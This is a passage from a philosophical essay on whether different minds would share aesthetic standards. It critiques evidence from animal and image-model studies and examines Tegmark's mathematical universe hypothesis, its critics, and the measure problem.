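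There are simpler explanations. Rusnak himself points out that people mostly upload photographs they like and share the best ones more widely, so models probably see many more good photographs than bad ones. Two students who have both read far more about France than Peru may well agree more about France, but this doesn't make France more real. Rusnak even says that people shape every part of these systems, including the data, the tasks and the designs.

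The photographs' subjects could also explain the models' agreement. If many of the beautiful ones were sunsets, the models might agree about them just because sunsets are easy to group together. A better test would use attractive and ugly versions of the same picture, like the edited images in *Aesthetics Without Semantics*.

### Why similar maps can hide opposite tastes

Even a perfect match between two models' maps wouldn't show that they had the same standard. Suppose the original mind gives three patterns the scores 1, 2 and 10 for beauty, and its twin gives them −1, −2 and −10. The differences between the scores are the same for both:

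| Pair of patterns | Difference for the original | Difference for the twin |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 | 1 |
| Second and third | 8 | 8 |
| First and third | 9 | 9 |

The two minds would place the patterns at the same distances from one another, so comparing nearest neighbours would find complete agreement. But the original likes the third pattern most, and the twin likes it least. This kind of measure can show at most that two minds notice the same differences, as Minsky expected aliens to do. It can't show which end of the scale they prefer, or whether they prefer either.

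Rusnak also appeals to Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's principle that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so systems that can perform them should resemble one another more. This is a good reason to expect capable minds to represent many of the same things, but it doesn't rule out the twin, which is as capable as the original. To find out whether models share a taste, researchers would have to study what they choose. Even then, a language model that chose short proofs might only be imitating what mathematicians have written.

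### What the minds that agreed have in common

Common origins can make agreement look like much stronger evidence of convergence than it is. Ten related species that agree can provide little more evidence than one. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a mind prefers symmetry. Ten minds that acquired their tastes separately would all prefer symmetry about once in a thousand cases ($1/2^{10}$). If all ten inherited the taste from one ancestor, a single toss would decide for all of them, so they would all prefer symmetry half the time.

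| Who agreed | What they agreed about | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| People and 16 other species, in the study by James and colleagues | Which of two sounds is better, slightly more often than chance | Related ears and brains in most cases, and the physics of sound |
| British and Chinese mathematicians, in the study by Sa and colleagues | The beauty of twenty equations | The human brain and similar training in mathematics |
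| Novices and mathematicians, as reported by Scientific American | Which arguments resemble which paintings | The human brain and perhaps a similar culture |
| Image models, in the study by Rusnak | Which photographs are similar | Photographs that people took and selected |

If two species inherited a taste from a common ancestor, or two models learned it from the same training data, we can infer almost nothing from their agreement about what an unrelated mind would like. But if two species acquired a taste separately because light and sound work the same way everywhere, that would be real convergence, and other species in our universe might well acquire it too. Such convergence wouldn't extend to possible minds in worlds with different physics, and it wouldn't show that the taste was correct.

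### A cleaner test

A cleaner test would need minds that didn't get their tastes from us or from each other. Researchers could try to create them by evolving simple agents in simulated worlds, without any pictures or text made by people. The worlds should differ in ways that might affect taste. For example, food could be symmetrical and poison lopsided in some worlds, the reverse in others, and symmetry could be unrelated to both in the rest. If the agents came to like symmetry only where it led them to food, the taste would be a product of their surroundings. If they liked it in every world, even where it led them to poison, the taste would need a more general explanation.

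The researchers would also have to separate liking from usefulness, as in the test with two equally convenient proofs. After the agents had evolved, the researchers could reward them equally for choosing a symmetrical or an asymmetrical pattern, and see whether any preference lasted as the agents learned that the rewards were equal.

Using many worlds wouldn't make the agents fully independent, because the same people would have designed them, and design choices can change what agents appear to prefer. In Bullock and Cliff's simulation, changing the number of orientations from four to sixteen turned an apparent preference for elaborate symmetry into a preference for plain colour. Different teams should therefore build the agents with different learning methods, and they should choose the test patterns before seeing what the agents like. Even then, agreement among the agents would be evidence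 about the kinds of mind that people know how to build, and somebody would still have to decide how much weight those kinds deserve among all possible minds.

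## The argument that physical reality is a mathematical structure

The animals, people and trained models that researchers have compared all exist under the same physical laws. Tegmark's mathematical universe hypothesis concerns all of reality, including any minds that exist under different laws. In *The Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark (2007) derives it from the external reality hypothesis, the assumption that a physical reality exists completely independently of humans. Many physicists accept this assumption without much thought, but Tegmark argues that it commits them to much more than they realise.

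### From an independent reality to a mathematical one

The argument has four steps:

1. An external physical reality exists independently of humans.
2. A complete description of it must make sense to any mind, including aliens and future supercomputers, so it can't rely on human concepts.
3. Only a mathematical structure has a description of that kind.
4. Two structures with the same relations are the same structure. So if reality has the same relations as some mathematical structure, reality is that structure.

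Tegmark calls the human concepts in a theory "baggage". Textbook quantum mechanics has some, because it adds postulates in plain English to its equations. Norse mythology, in which the trunk of a giant tree supports the Earth, is all baggage, since it doesn't define "tree" or "Earth". One could reduce the baggage by describing the tree as an arrangement of atoms, and the atoms as a state of a quantum field. Tegmark thinks a true theory of everything would have no baggage. It would contain only abstract elements and the relations between them, and the elements' labels would mean nothing by themselves.

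His example is a structure with two elements, which mathematicians call the group with two elements. Here it is in two notations and in words:

| Numbers | Letters | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 = 0 | e × e = e | Even and even make even |
| 0 + 1 = 1 | e × a = a | Even and odd make odd |
| 1 + 0 = 1 | a × e = a | Odd and even make odd |
| 1 + 1 = 0 | a × a = e | Odd and odd make even |

If you write e for 0, a for 1 and × for +, the first column turns into the second. In symbols, let $f(0) = e$ and $f(1) = a$. Then for any two elements $x$ and $y$,

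$$f(x + y) = f(x) \times f(y)$$

A one-to-one translation that preserves every relation in this way is called an isomorphism. Minsky's arithmetic without the number 4 is ordinary arithmetic because the two are isomorphic.

Tegmark also gives the structure a code number, 11220000110. The first three digits mean that there is one set, one relation and two elements in the set. The next four mean that the relation takes two elements of that set and returns one element of it. The last four, 0110, are the results in the table. Changing a single digit gives 11220001110, the code for Boolean algebra, the logic of true and false. The notation is arbitrary, but once we have chosen it, the structure determines the code.

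### Whether an independent reality has a complete description

Solipsists reject the external reality hypothesis, and so may physicists who think there is no reality without observation. Jannes (2009), in *Some comments on "The Mathematical Universe"*, accepts the hypothesis as a working assumption for science, as long as "reality" means the physical world we could observe. If "reality" meant a realm of mathematical objects such as perfect triangles, he says, the argument would assume what it sets out to prove.

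The argument's weakest point is that the external reality hypothesis doesn't rule out a reality that is independent of us but has no complete description. In Hut, Alford and Tegmark (2005), *On Math, Matter and Mind*, a debate between three physicists, Mark Alford doubts that any framework, present or future, will capture all of reality. Quantum mechanics overturned ideas that earlier physicists had thought beyond question, and that could happen again. He adds that as experiments become more expensive, a theory might survive as "final" only because nobody can afford to test it further.

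Tegmark replies that this would be a limit of human minds, not of nature. He finds it almost tautological that nature obeys some fundamental laws. His reply addresses the worry that people may never find the laws, but Alford also doubts that a final set exists. A reader of a review of Tegmark's book suggested that the universe might require an infinite series of mathematical models, each more precise than the last. Tegmark could count the whole series as one structure, but then no alien or computer could ever finish reading the "complete description", and the appeal to what other minds could understand would give his argument little support.

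Alford also doubts that other minds would share our mathematics. He imagines "pragmatic aliens" who consider Fermat's last theorem proved because they have checked millions of examples. They see little difference between the small chance that their search missed an exception and the small chance that we overlooked a mistake in our proof. Other aliens might build machines by rules of thumb and do nothing we would recognise as mathematics. Tegmark answers that such aliens would be exploring another part of the same mathematical landscape.

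Jannes prefers to consider the non-human minds we already know. Chimpanzees can learn to add with written digits, and one parrot seems to have grasped something like zero, but no non-human animal understands advanced mathematics. He concludes that mathematics is at least partly a human construction. His evidence counts against the idea that all minds arrive at our mathematics. It is weaker against Tegmark's second step, which requires a description free of human concepts, but not one that every creature can understand. Chimpanzees can't follow a proof that there are infinitely many primes, but that doesn't show that the proof depends on human concepts.

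### Whether bare relations leave anything out

If a complete theory contains no human concepts, it can't include an explanation of which part of the mathematics is a tree. Tegmark has to show that someone could work this out from the structure alone. He admits he has no complete method and suggests starting with the structure's symmetries.

Jannes offers an example in which the observable facts seem to be missing from the mathematics. A weight on an ideal spring takes the same time to bob up and down whether the movement is large or small. A pendulum takes longer over a wide swing than over a narrow one. Anyone with a ruler and a clock can tell the two apart. But a change of coordinates lets physicists describe both with the same equations:

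$$H = P, \qquad Q = t + Q_0$$

Here $H$ is the energy, $t$ is the time, $Q$ and $P$ are the new coordinates, and $Q_0$ is the initial value of $Q$. Jannes concludes that the mathematics doesn't capture all of the physical content.

The equations no longer connect the new coordinates to the distances that a ruler would measure. Tegmark can answer that the ruler is part of the universe too, so a complete structure would include its relations to the weight and the pendulum, and those relations differ. Jannes notes that the trick generally fails for oscillators that move in two or more dimensions, and the universe is much more complicated than that. Although his example is good evidence that a description of an isolated system can leave out observable features, it gives little reason to think that a description of the whole universe must.

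Bernal, Sánchez and Soler Gil (2008), in *Physics from scratch*, give Tegmark some support. They begin with a bare four-dimensional mathematical space and add a symmetry condition on the coordinate systems at each point. In physical terms, if one standard observer finds that another's clock runs at a certain rate relative to their own, the other must find the same rate for the first observer's clock, and something similar must hold for lengths. They prove that only four kinds of spacetime satisfy the condition. The first is the kind in general relativity, and the second generalises Newton's. The third is a mathematical counterpart of the second that classical physics doesn't use, and in the fourth, time is no different from the dimensions of space.

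It is impressive that such a simple condition narrows the possibilities so much. But Bernal and colleagues assumed four dimensions from the start, and they recognised Newton's and Einstein's spacetimes by comparing the results with physics they already knew. An alien mathematician with no experience of our universe would have had only the four structures and no way to tell which of them anyone could live in.

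Experience is harder to explain as part of a mathematical structure than spacetime is. Tegmark holds that a mathematical structure never changes and contains a universe's whole history. He compares two orbiting particles, seen from outside the structure, to two intertwined strands of spaghetti. In his account, an observer is a thick bundle of strands whose pattern stores and processes information. The observer feels the series of perceptions along the bundle as the passage of time. The online essay *Several Arguments Against the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis* objects that if we were only mathematical objects, we shouldn't expect to feel that we are moving through time.

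Bernal and colleagues share this worry and add that subjective perceptions in general remain unexplained. They concede that general relativity has the same trouble with time, but point out that most people don't claim general relativity is all there is. Tegmark does claim this about his structure, so he can't leave experience for another theory to explain. He thinks consciousness is the way information feels when a system processes it, and admits he hasn't proved this.

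### Whether a perfect description is the thing described

Even if mathematics describes the world completely, it still seems odd to say that the world *is* mathematics. The blog Rationally Speaking (2013) suggests that Tegmark may be confusing the physical with the mathematical. In the 2005 debate, Piet Hut called Tegmark's claim a category mistake. Hut said that a particular chair exists and differs from a chair in general, but that he had never come across a particular triangle with an existence of its own. Tegmark replied that the entire universe is one structure and that particular chairs are parts of it.

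A lamp with a push-button illustrates the dispute. If 0 means "don't press" and 1 means "press", then 1 + 1 = 0, because two presses leave the lamp as it was. The other three combinations also match the table. But nobody would say that the lamp is the group with two elements, since it also has a weight, a colour and a place on the desk. Tegmark would agree, and would add all of these to the description as further relations. If we listed every relation the lamp has to anything, what would be left to make it more than a structure?

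Max Tegmark says that any property of the universe that mathematics can't describe would have no observable effects, and that the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific claims must be testable, would have objected to believing in it. This puts Tegmark's critics in the awkward position of defending a property that makes no difference to any experiment.

But the rule that structures with the same relations are identical comes from mathematics, where a structure is by definition nothing more than its relations. The rule applies to the physical world only if the world is also nothing more than its relations, which is what Tegmark is trying to prove. He would reply that he has already ruled out anything more, because a complete description needs no human concepts and so can only list relations. The argument then rests on the assumption that reality has such a description. Someone who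 thinks that the look of red is real, and that no list of relations captures it, will reject this assumption but can still accept that the world exists independently of us.

In *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson readily accepts that the physical world is isomorphic to a mathematical structure, and thinks this claim should be ready for a first-year science class. But he doesn't see what Tegmark adds by saying that the world *is* the structure, and calls the hypothesis "devoid of content". Alford made a similar complaint in 2005, comparing Tegmark's talk of people as "self-aware substructures" to describing a dark room by saying "I have few visual sensations".

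Tegmark replied in the comments on Aaronson's review. He asked for an example of a world that is isomorphic to a mathematical structure without being one, and asked which extra properties would make the difference. He also said that many of his own first-year students would reject even the weaker claim, because they believe in souls or a god that no equation could describe.

Another reader asked Aaronson about Tegmark's point that fundamental particles have only mathematical properties. Aaronson wondered what any other kind of property would be. He suggested that even if every electron turned out to have its own serial number, that would just be one more mathematical property. This helps Tegmark, because it suggests that no property would be left out of a mathematical description. But it also helps Aaronson, because if every property that anyone could discover counts as mathematical, calling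 the world mathematical doesn't distinguish it from any other world we might have found ourselves in.

### The usefulness of mathematics

Tegmark also argues from the success of physics. The physicist Eugene Wigner wrote in an essay that the usefulness of mathematics in the natural sciences was close to mysterious and had no rational explanation. Tegmark proposes that mathematics is useful because nature is a mathematical structure, which physicists are uncovering bit by bit. He notes that the standard model of particle physics revealed still more mathematical order after Wigner's essay, and says he knows of no other compelling explanation for the trend.

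Another explanation, from Jannes, is that mathematics is an abstract and very flexible language, so people can apply it to almost anything. Economists and demographers use differential equations, but hardly anyone concludes that a population is a differential equation. Alford adds that physics has strongly influenced mathematics. If future physicists need methods we wouldn't recognise as mathematics, mathematicians may adopt them just because they work.

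These replies explain why the world always has some mathematical description, but not why such short descriptions work so well. Aaronson points out that anything anyone can describe has a mathematical description, even if it is only a gigantic list of everything that will ever happen. He finds it surprising that, local details aside, the laws of nature are simple and use ideas that mathematicians had found important for their own reasons.

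Tegmark's hypothesis doesn't explain that fact by itself. A row of a trillion coin tosses, with the relation of being next to each other, is also a mathematical structure. If our world were like that, it would fit his hypothesis, but mathematics would be almost useless for predicting it. He therefore needs another reason to expect a structure with simple laws. One candidate, which he takes from Wigner, is that observers who can recognize regularities can probably exist only in a world that has them.

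### The claim that every structure exists

So far the hypothesis concerns only our own universe. In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* (1997), Tegmark had already made the broader proposal that everything that exists mathematically also exists physically. Like David Hilbert, he takes mathematical existence to mean freedom from contradiction.

Tegmark sorts proposals for other universes into four levels. Level I consists of regions of our own space too far away for us to see, Level II of regions where the physical constants may differ, and Level III of the branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Level IV is the collection of all mathematical structures, so even the fundamental equations vary within it.

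Tegmark accepts it because the alternative seems arbitrary. The proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron, but a structure in which the ratio was 1,996 would be just as consistent, and so would one with 17 dimensions of space and five of time. If only some structures exist physically, something must have selected them, and the physicist John Wheeler asked why these equations and not others. If every structure exists, there is no selection to explain, and instead of asking why these laws hold, we ask which structure we are in. Tegmark compares the answer to a telephone number, since nobody expects a deep reason for the digits of their own number when other people have the other numbers.

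The Level IV multiverse explains a single universe by supposing that all of them exist. Tegmark answers the objection that this is extravagant by arguing that a whole collection can be simpler to describe than one of its members. A tiny program lists all the whole numbers, but a long number with patternless digits has no short description. Similarly, he says, specifying our universe alone might take an enormous amount of information, while specifying "all structures" takes none. So the multiverse is simple to specify even though it contains an extravagant amount. Jannes makes a related complaint about the belief that mathematical objects exist independently of us, which he says violates Occam's razor.

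Tegmark wrote in 2007 that anyone who accepts the mathematical universe hypothesis must also accept the Level IV multiverse. This inference is too quick, because someone could hold that our universe is a mathematical structure and that most other structures exist only as the number seven does. Jannes makes the same objection, that the mathematical existence of many structures doesn't imply a physical multiverse.

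But Tegmark can ask anyone who takes this position what physical existence adds to a universe that is nothing more than its relations. If someone perfectly described a consistent world, down to the last relation, including its inhabitants and their thoughts, the inhabitants would have the same reasons for believing themselves real whether their world existed physically or only on paper. Either physical existence is something beyond the relations, in which case our universe isn't just a structure, or the inhabitants are as real as we are. The second answer is hard to believe, but it is more consistent for someone who has accepted Tegmark's argument up to this point.

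### The complaint that anything goes

A common objection is that if everything exists, the theory can't predict anything. One version is a supposed proof that God exists in our universe. If all imaginable universes exist, then one of them contains an omnipotent God, who can enter all the others, including ours.

Tegmark replies that people can imagine many things that aren't mathematical structures. Take the sentence "God created Adam and Eve". If we remove everything that the words bring with them, we have three elements and one relation $R$, where

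$$R(s_1, s_2) \quad \text{and} \quad R(s_1, s_3)$$

hold and no other pair is related. That structure exists, but $s_1$ isn't omnipotent and can't enter anything. To put omnipotence back, somebody would have to define it through further elements and relations, and it isn't clear that this is possible. Mathematicians publish existence proofs precisely because consistency is hard to achieve.

The physicist Don Page raised a different objection, that structures can contradict each other and so can't exist together. If spacetime exists in one and not in another, he argues, they can't both be right. Tegmark answers that structures don't make statements, so they can't contradict each other. One universe can contain spacetime and another not, just as one house can have a cellar and another not.

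Tegmark is less convincing about milder miracles. Critics say that some universes must be much like ours except that water sometimes turns into wine. He points out that known physics already allows such events, with probabilities so small that nobody will ever see one. He adds that it is far from obvious that any structure could have frequent miracles and still be regular enough for observers to evolve. But a universe with one miracle in its history would be regular enough. To explain why we shouldn't expect to live in such a universe, he has to say how much weight it gets compared with universes that have no miracles, which is the measure problem.

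### Gödel's theorems and computable structures

Tegmark long wondered whether Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems would refute his hypothesis. The theorems apply to any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Such a system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove (the first theorem), and it cannot prove its own consistency (the second). If mathematics has such gaps, a universe made of mathematics might be undefined in places, or might even contain a hidden contradiction, in which case it wouldn't exist.

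Two questions about a whole number $n$ illustrate what "undefined" might mean. The first is whether $n$ is prime. A program can try every possible smaller divisor, and it is certain to stop with the right answer. The second is whether there are any twin primes (primes that differ by two) beyond $n$. A program can search upwards and stop when it finds a pair, but if there are none, it will run for ever. In 2007 nobody knew of a program certain to answer the second question for every $n$. Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no such program is possible for some other questions about whole numbers.

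In the 2005 debate, Alford used Gödel's theorem to argue that Tegmark's position was contradictory. Tegmark called himself a formalist, meaning that he took mathematics to be the study of what follows from rules for manipulating symbols, but he also held the Platonist view that mathematical truths are "out there". Alford argued that these views are incompatible because, in any sufficiently powerful system, some truths don't follow from the rules. Tegmark responded by suggesting that only structures without undecidable statements exist physically. By 2007 he had developed this into the computable universe hypothesis, according to which programs that always halt can compute all the relations in the structure we live in.

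The restriction has some advantages. Every computable structure has a finite description, so one can list them all. The collection of all of them has infinitely many basic relations, so it isn't a computable structure and can't be a member of itself. This avoids the kind of paradox that arises from the set of all sets, which Hut had worried about. People in a computable universe could still think about undecidable statements, much as an ordinary computer can prove theorems about arithmetic.

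Tegmark may not have needed to retreat, however. Gödel's first theorem is about what people or machines can prove from a list of axioms. It doesn't imply that the whole numbers themselves are indefinite. On the usual view, either there are infinitely many twin primes or there aren't, even if no proof ever settles the question. Tegmark defines a structure by its elements and relations rather than by axioms, so he could have given up formalism and kept all the structures. The retreat makes sense mainly if, as he was inclined to think in 2007, a relation isn't properly defined unless a program can compute it.

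### What the retreat costs

Tegmark acknowledges that virtually all successful physical theories violate the computable universe hypothesis. They use the continuum, the unbroken line of real numbers, to represent quantities such as distance, time and field strength. A typical real number has infinitely many digits with no pattern, so no one could enter it in full into a program.

One solution would be to keep only the algebraic numbers, which are the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, such as $x^2 = 2$. Programs can handle these exactly. But π isn't algebraic, and the integral of an algebraic function often isn't either, which causes serious problems for the differential equations of classical physics.

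The other solution is to suppose that nature is discrete and only looks continuous. Water looks continuous but consists of molecules, and physicists already replace continuous space with a grid of points when they simulate their theories on computers. Tegmark says that nobody has measured anything to more than about 15 significant digits, and that no experiment has depended on the continuum being real. This leaves open the possibility of a discrete world, but he doesn't have a discrete theory that could replace the continuous ones.

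The restriction also weakens two of his other arguments. One is that the success of mathematical physics is evidence that the world is a mathematical structure. But if only computable structures exist, the structures used in those successful theories don't exist. He can reply that they approximate a computable structure that does, but nobody has found that structure.

He had also objected that it would be arbitrary for some structures to exist physically and others not, yet he now says that only the computable ones do. He recognises that this may seem to give up a philosophical advantage of his view. He guesses that the excluded structures were never properly defined, so nothing real is missing. If he is right, his answer to Wheeler's question still holds. But if the continuum is as well defined as most mathematicians believe, he still has to explain why only the computable structures exist.

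The rule that structures with the same relations are identical becomes harder to apply, because there may be no general procedure for deciding whether two programs compute the same relation. There may therefore be no general way to tell whether two descriptions are of the same universe. An even stricter hypothesis, that only finite structures exist, would solve this problem, because a program can always compare two finite tables.

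### Scott Alexander and his critics

In 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, applied the hypothesis to an online dispute about religion in *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*. Some theists argue that the constants of physics are so well suited to life that somebody must have chosen them. Alexander replies that if every mathematical structure exists, some will have suitable constants anyway, and only those will contain observers. He adds that he doesn't have to prove Tegmark right, because an argument that only God could explain the constants fails if anything else could.

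In *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, Alexander responds to a reader who objected that mathematical objects are necessary only within a game whose rules we have accepted, and that it is another matter to say they exist outside our minds. Alexander thinks the objection is strong but that one can avoid it. In Tolkien's mythology, God turns a possible world into a real one by giving it a Secret Fire, and Alexander takes Tegmark to mean that there is no such fire. On this reading, we live in a possible world whose full description includes the fact that we are conscious, much as we can say that unicorns have one horn although there aren't any.

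He offers the Mandelbrot set as an aid to intuition. It is an endlessly intricate shape that comes from repeatedly applying the rule

$$z \mapsto z^2 + c$$

and nobody had to put the intricacy in. If some more complicated shape of this kind encoded a working brain, would there be something it was like to be that brain? Anyone who says yes has little reason to demand a Secret Fire for our world. But the example won't persuade someone who says no, and Alexander himself calls consciousness the main challenge to any materialist view of the universe.

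Another reader said that the hypothesis would have stopped physics if people had believed it earlier. In 1875 nobody knew how the Sun could have burned for billions of years. A believer might have said that it must have, since otherwise we wouldn't have had time to evolve, and the believer would then have missed nuclear energy. Alexander answers that Tegmark's view favours laws simple enough to fit on a chalkboard, so a believer should keep looking for a simpler law that explains several facts at once. This is a good reason to keep doing physics, but the preference for simple laws comes from giving simple structures more weight, and doesn't follow from the claim that all structures exist.

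The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues from this weakness that infinitely many structures match our world until one second from now and then turn to jelly, while infinitely many others carry on as usual. If both infinities are the same size, why expect our world to carry on? Alexander replies that any theory with infinitely many observers has this problem, and that the solution is to give the structures unequal weights that add up to one. He grants that nobody has found a perfectly objective way to choose the weights.

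The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga raised the related problem of Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form when particles happen to come together in the right arrangement. Almost any universe could produce one eventually, while very few have constants that allow life to evolve, so most observers might be chance brains with jumbled experiences. Alexander replied that ordinary observers would still be far more common. On one estimate, a universe like ours produces such a brain every $10^{500}$ years, so its chance of having produced one in its first $10^{10}$ years is about $1/10^{490}$. If a universe with life has about $10^{10}$ ordinary observers, it would take about $10^{500}$ universes of that age to produce as many chance brains, whereas an often-cited estimate is that about one universe in $10^{229}$ allows life.

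Alexander calls both estimates "extremely made up". He also counts only universes young enough to have stars, and acknowledges that a universe that lasts forever would eventually contain more brains formed by chance than ordinary observers. His calculation therefore weakens Climenhaga's objection but does not remove it.

### Whether anyone could test it

Several readers asked Alexander whether the hypothesis was falsifiable, and he replied that falsifiability is overrated. Nobody can refute the theory that the Devil planted all the dinosaur fossils, he argued, and we reject it because the theory that dinosaurs lived is simpler. This is a fair account of how people choose between theories that fit the same evidence, but it doesn't settle the matter in Tegmark's favour. His critics can call their theory simpler because it has only one universe, while he can call his simpler because his collection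 of universes takes no information to specify.

Tegmark thinks the hypothesis is testable, and his first prediction is that physicists will keep finding mathematical regularities in nature. Jannes expects the same simply because mathematics is a flexible language. Aaronson asks how anyone would recognise a discovery that mathematics couldn't describe, or write a paper about it. So the prediction will probably come true whether or not the world is a mathematical structure.

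Tegmark also says that a convincing demonstration of true randomness would refute his hypothesis, since nothing in an unchanging structure can happen by chance. But he explains the apparent randomness of quantum mechanics by saying that every outcome occurs in some branch, and he could explain any other random-looking event the same way. It is hard to think of an experiment that would rule out that explanation.

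The Level IV multiverse offers a more substantial test. If every structure exists, our universe should be fairly typical of those that contain observers. Our space has three dimensions, for example, although structures with more are equally consistent. Tegmark wrote in 1997 that our having only three would refute the theory if observers could live in spaces with more. He argues that they couldn't, partly because atoms wouldn't be stable there. Any clear case of fine-tuning that observers didn't need would count against the theory.

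*Physics from scratch* includes the view of one of its three authors that there may already be such a case. Universes whose physical constants drift slightly might vastly outnumber those whose constants stay fixed, yet the constants in our universe seem to stay fixed. Tegmark could reply that even a tiny drift would prevent observers from existing. But if he could give the same kind of reply for every unexpected regularity, the test would never fail.

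Aaronson makes a broader version of this complaint. If the laws of physics turn out to be elegant, Tegmark can say that the universe is mathematical, and if they turn out to be messy, he can say that we live in a random universe among those that allow life. To rule this out, he would have to say in advance how elegant a typical inhabited universe is. Aaronson illustrates the difficulty with a much easier question, which is what fraction of the multiverse consists of worlds that contain only a single cube. Answering it requires choosing a programming language for describing worlds and deciding whether a cube needs faces or only corners and edges.

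Tegmark compares his multiverse to the inside of a black hole, which nobody can observe but physicists accept because general relativity has passed other tests. The comparison isn't fair, because his hypothesis hasn't passed comparable tests. General relativity predicted how much the Sun would bend starlight before anyone had measured it accurately, whereas the mathematical universe hypothesis hasn't yet produced a number that an observation could have contradicted.

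## Whether a mathematical universe would give its minds shared standards

Tegmark proposes that every mathematical structure exists physically. Nobody seems to have argued from this to a shared standard of beauty or value, but one can build such an argument from claims that different people have defended. Tegmark thinks all observers would discover the same basic mathematics. He and Schmidhuber have both suggested that simple structures should get more weight than complicated ones, which might make minds with simple tastes typical. Some writers on the forum LessWrong treat those weights as a measure of how much a mind cares about each universe, which would make simplicity one of its values from the start.

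If every mathematical structure exists, so does every mind that a structure could contain, including the twin that loves patternless rows. Keeping only the computable structures doesn't exclude the twin, because a program could compute its taste by reversing the sign of a compression score. So a mathematical universe would contain minds that disagree, and it could support at most the claim that almost all minds, or a non-negligible fraction of them, share a standard.

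If our universe is a mathematical structure but other such structures don't exist physically, the hypothesis hardly bears on whether minds would share a standard of beauty or value. We would still have to learn about the minds in our world by studying them.

### Discovering the same mathematics

In 1997 Tegmark imagined giving an observer of any kind the rules of Boolean algebra and asking it to list the theorems. The rules use symbols for "not" and "or" but none for "and". The observer would apply them blindly at first, but it would soon notice that certain strings recur and abbreviate them to save effort, so it would almost certainly arrive at "and" and "implies". Later it might discover truth tables, which would let it list the theorems mechanically. Long strings of "not" might lead it to counting, and to odd and even numbers.

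An observer that started with the theory of whole numbers would be led to much more advanced mathematics, because some theorems about whole numbers, such as Fermat's last theorem, are easiest to prove with it. An observer that started almost anywhere else would eventually reach the whole numbers. Tegmark says that "all roads lead to the integers", and expects all observers to draw much the same map of mathematics, though each would take more interest in the regions relevant to its own physics.

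Unlike Minsky's experiment with small machines, this argument doesn't depend much on where the search begins. But it doesn't depend on the mathematical universe hypothesis either, since an observer made of something no equation could describe would be just as able to list theorems. These observers come to share a set of concepts and a practical reason to abbreviate. The twin would invent "and" as quickly as anyone else, but might still prefer the long strings it replaced.

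Tegmark's remark about symmetry looks more promising, since people find symmetry beautiful. In the same 1997 paper he wrote that symmetries are "more the rule than the exception" in mathematical structures. The elements of a set start out alike, and it takes further axioms to tell them apart. A three-dimensional vector space, for example, has rotational symmetry because nothing in its definition picks out a direction. If most structures have symmetries, minds everywhere would be surrounded by symmetry.

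Yet in 2007 Tegmark pointed out that Boolean algebra, the real numbers and the integers (the whole numbers, including the negative ones) have no symmetries apart from leaving everything in place. The integers, the structure that all lines of inquiry are said to reach, lose their other symmetry when multiplication is included. If addition is the only relation, we can swap every number with its negative, because 2 + 3 = 5 becomes (−2) + (−3) = −5, which is still true. But the same swap turns 2 × 3 = 6 into (−2) × (−3) = −6, which is false.

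The two remarks are compatible, since adding relations can destroy symmetry. But a world complicated enough to contain minds has a great many relations.

Suppose a structure has 20 elements, and a coin toss decides for each pair whether they are related. Swapping two elements is a symmetry only if each of the other 18 is related to both of them or to neither. The chance of this is $1/2^{18}$, and there are 190 pairs, so the chance that any swap is a symmetry is less than one in a thousand. Rearrangements that move more elements have to match even more relations. Mathematicians have proved that as such structures grow, the share of them with any symmetry shrinks towards zero.

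Our laws of physics have many symmetries, so our world is not like those coin tosses. But whether it is typical in this respect depends on how we count structures. Even if it is typical, minds that saw symmetry everywhere might take it for granted and value whatever broke it.

### The measure problem

Any claim about what most minds in the Level IV multiverse are like needs a measure. If that multiverse exists, predictions in physics need one too. Tegmark's method for predicting what you will see next is to find every observer, in every structure, whose perceptions so far match yours exactly, count them all equally, and check what each perceives a moment later. If three quarters of them see the sun rise, the method gives you a 75% chance of seeing it too.

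Infinitely many structures can't all have equal weight. If each had a billionth of the total weight, a billion and one of them would together have more than the total. If each had zero weight, every prediction would require dividing zero by zero.

Schmidhuber gives a reason to reject equal weights even when the number of possibilities is finite. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, he points out that nearly all possible histories of a universe are irregular, and that most continuations of any history are unrelated to what came before. Suppose a universe's history so far is a thousand zeros. The next 20 binary digits could form any of $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ sequences, and only one is all zeros. If every continuation had the same weight, inhabitants who expected the pattern to hold would be wrong more than 999,999 times in a million, however much they had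 learned.

Damgaard (2024), in *Existence, consciousness, and ethics*, calls this result "complete chaos". If every imaginable experience counted once, seeing a dropped ball pass through the table would be as likely as seeing it bounce. Our experience is nothing like that, so Damgaard concludes that the mathematical universe hypothesis can't be right without an extra axiom that orders observers.

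Tegmark argues that the measure problem isn't a fatal objection to Level IV in particular, because cosmologists haven't solved it even for the Level II multiverse. This may be a reason not to reject the hypothesis yet, but it doesn't help anyone use the hypothesis to show that most minds agree.

Tegmark's hypothesis might still help, though. Earlier arguments about what almost all minds are like failed because nothing determined how much weight each mind should have. If the Level IV multiverse exists, something must determine the weights, or we would have no reason to expect a ball to bounce. The same weights might also settle what share of minds love short proofs. The hypothesis doesn't specify the weights, but it gives us a reason to think that there are correct ones.

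### Giving simple structures more weight

Tegmark suggests, tentatively, that a structure whose code is $n$ bits long might have the weight

$$w = 2^{-n}$$

One can picture this as throwing a dart at the line between 0 and 1, writing the point it hits as a row of binary digits, and seeing whose code the row begins with. A particular 10-bit code comes up once in 1,024 throws and a particular 20-bit code once in 1,048,576. The simpler structure therefore outweighs the more complicated one by

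$$\frac{2^{-10}}{2^{-20}} = 2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

to 1. But 1,024 structures with 20-bit codes weigh exactly as much together as the one with the 10-bit code.

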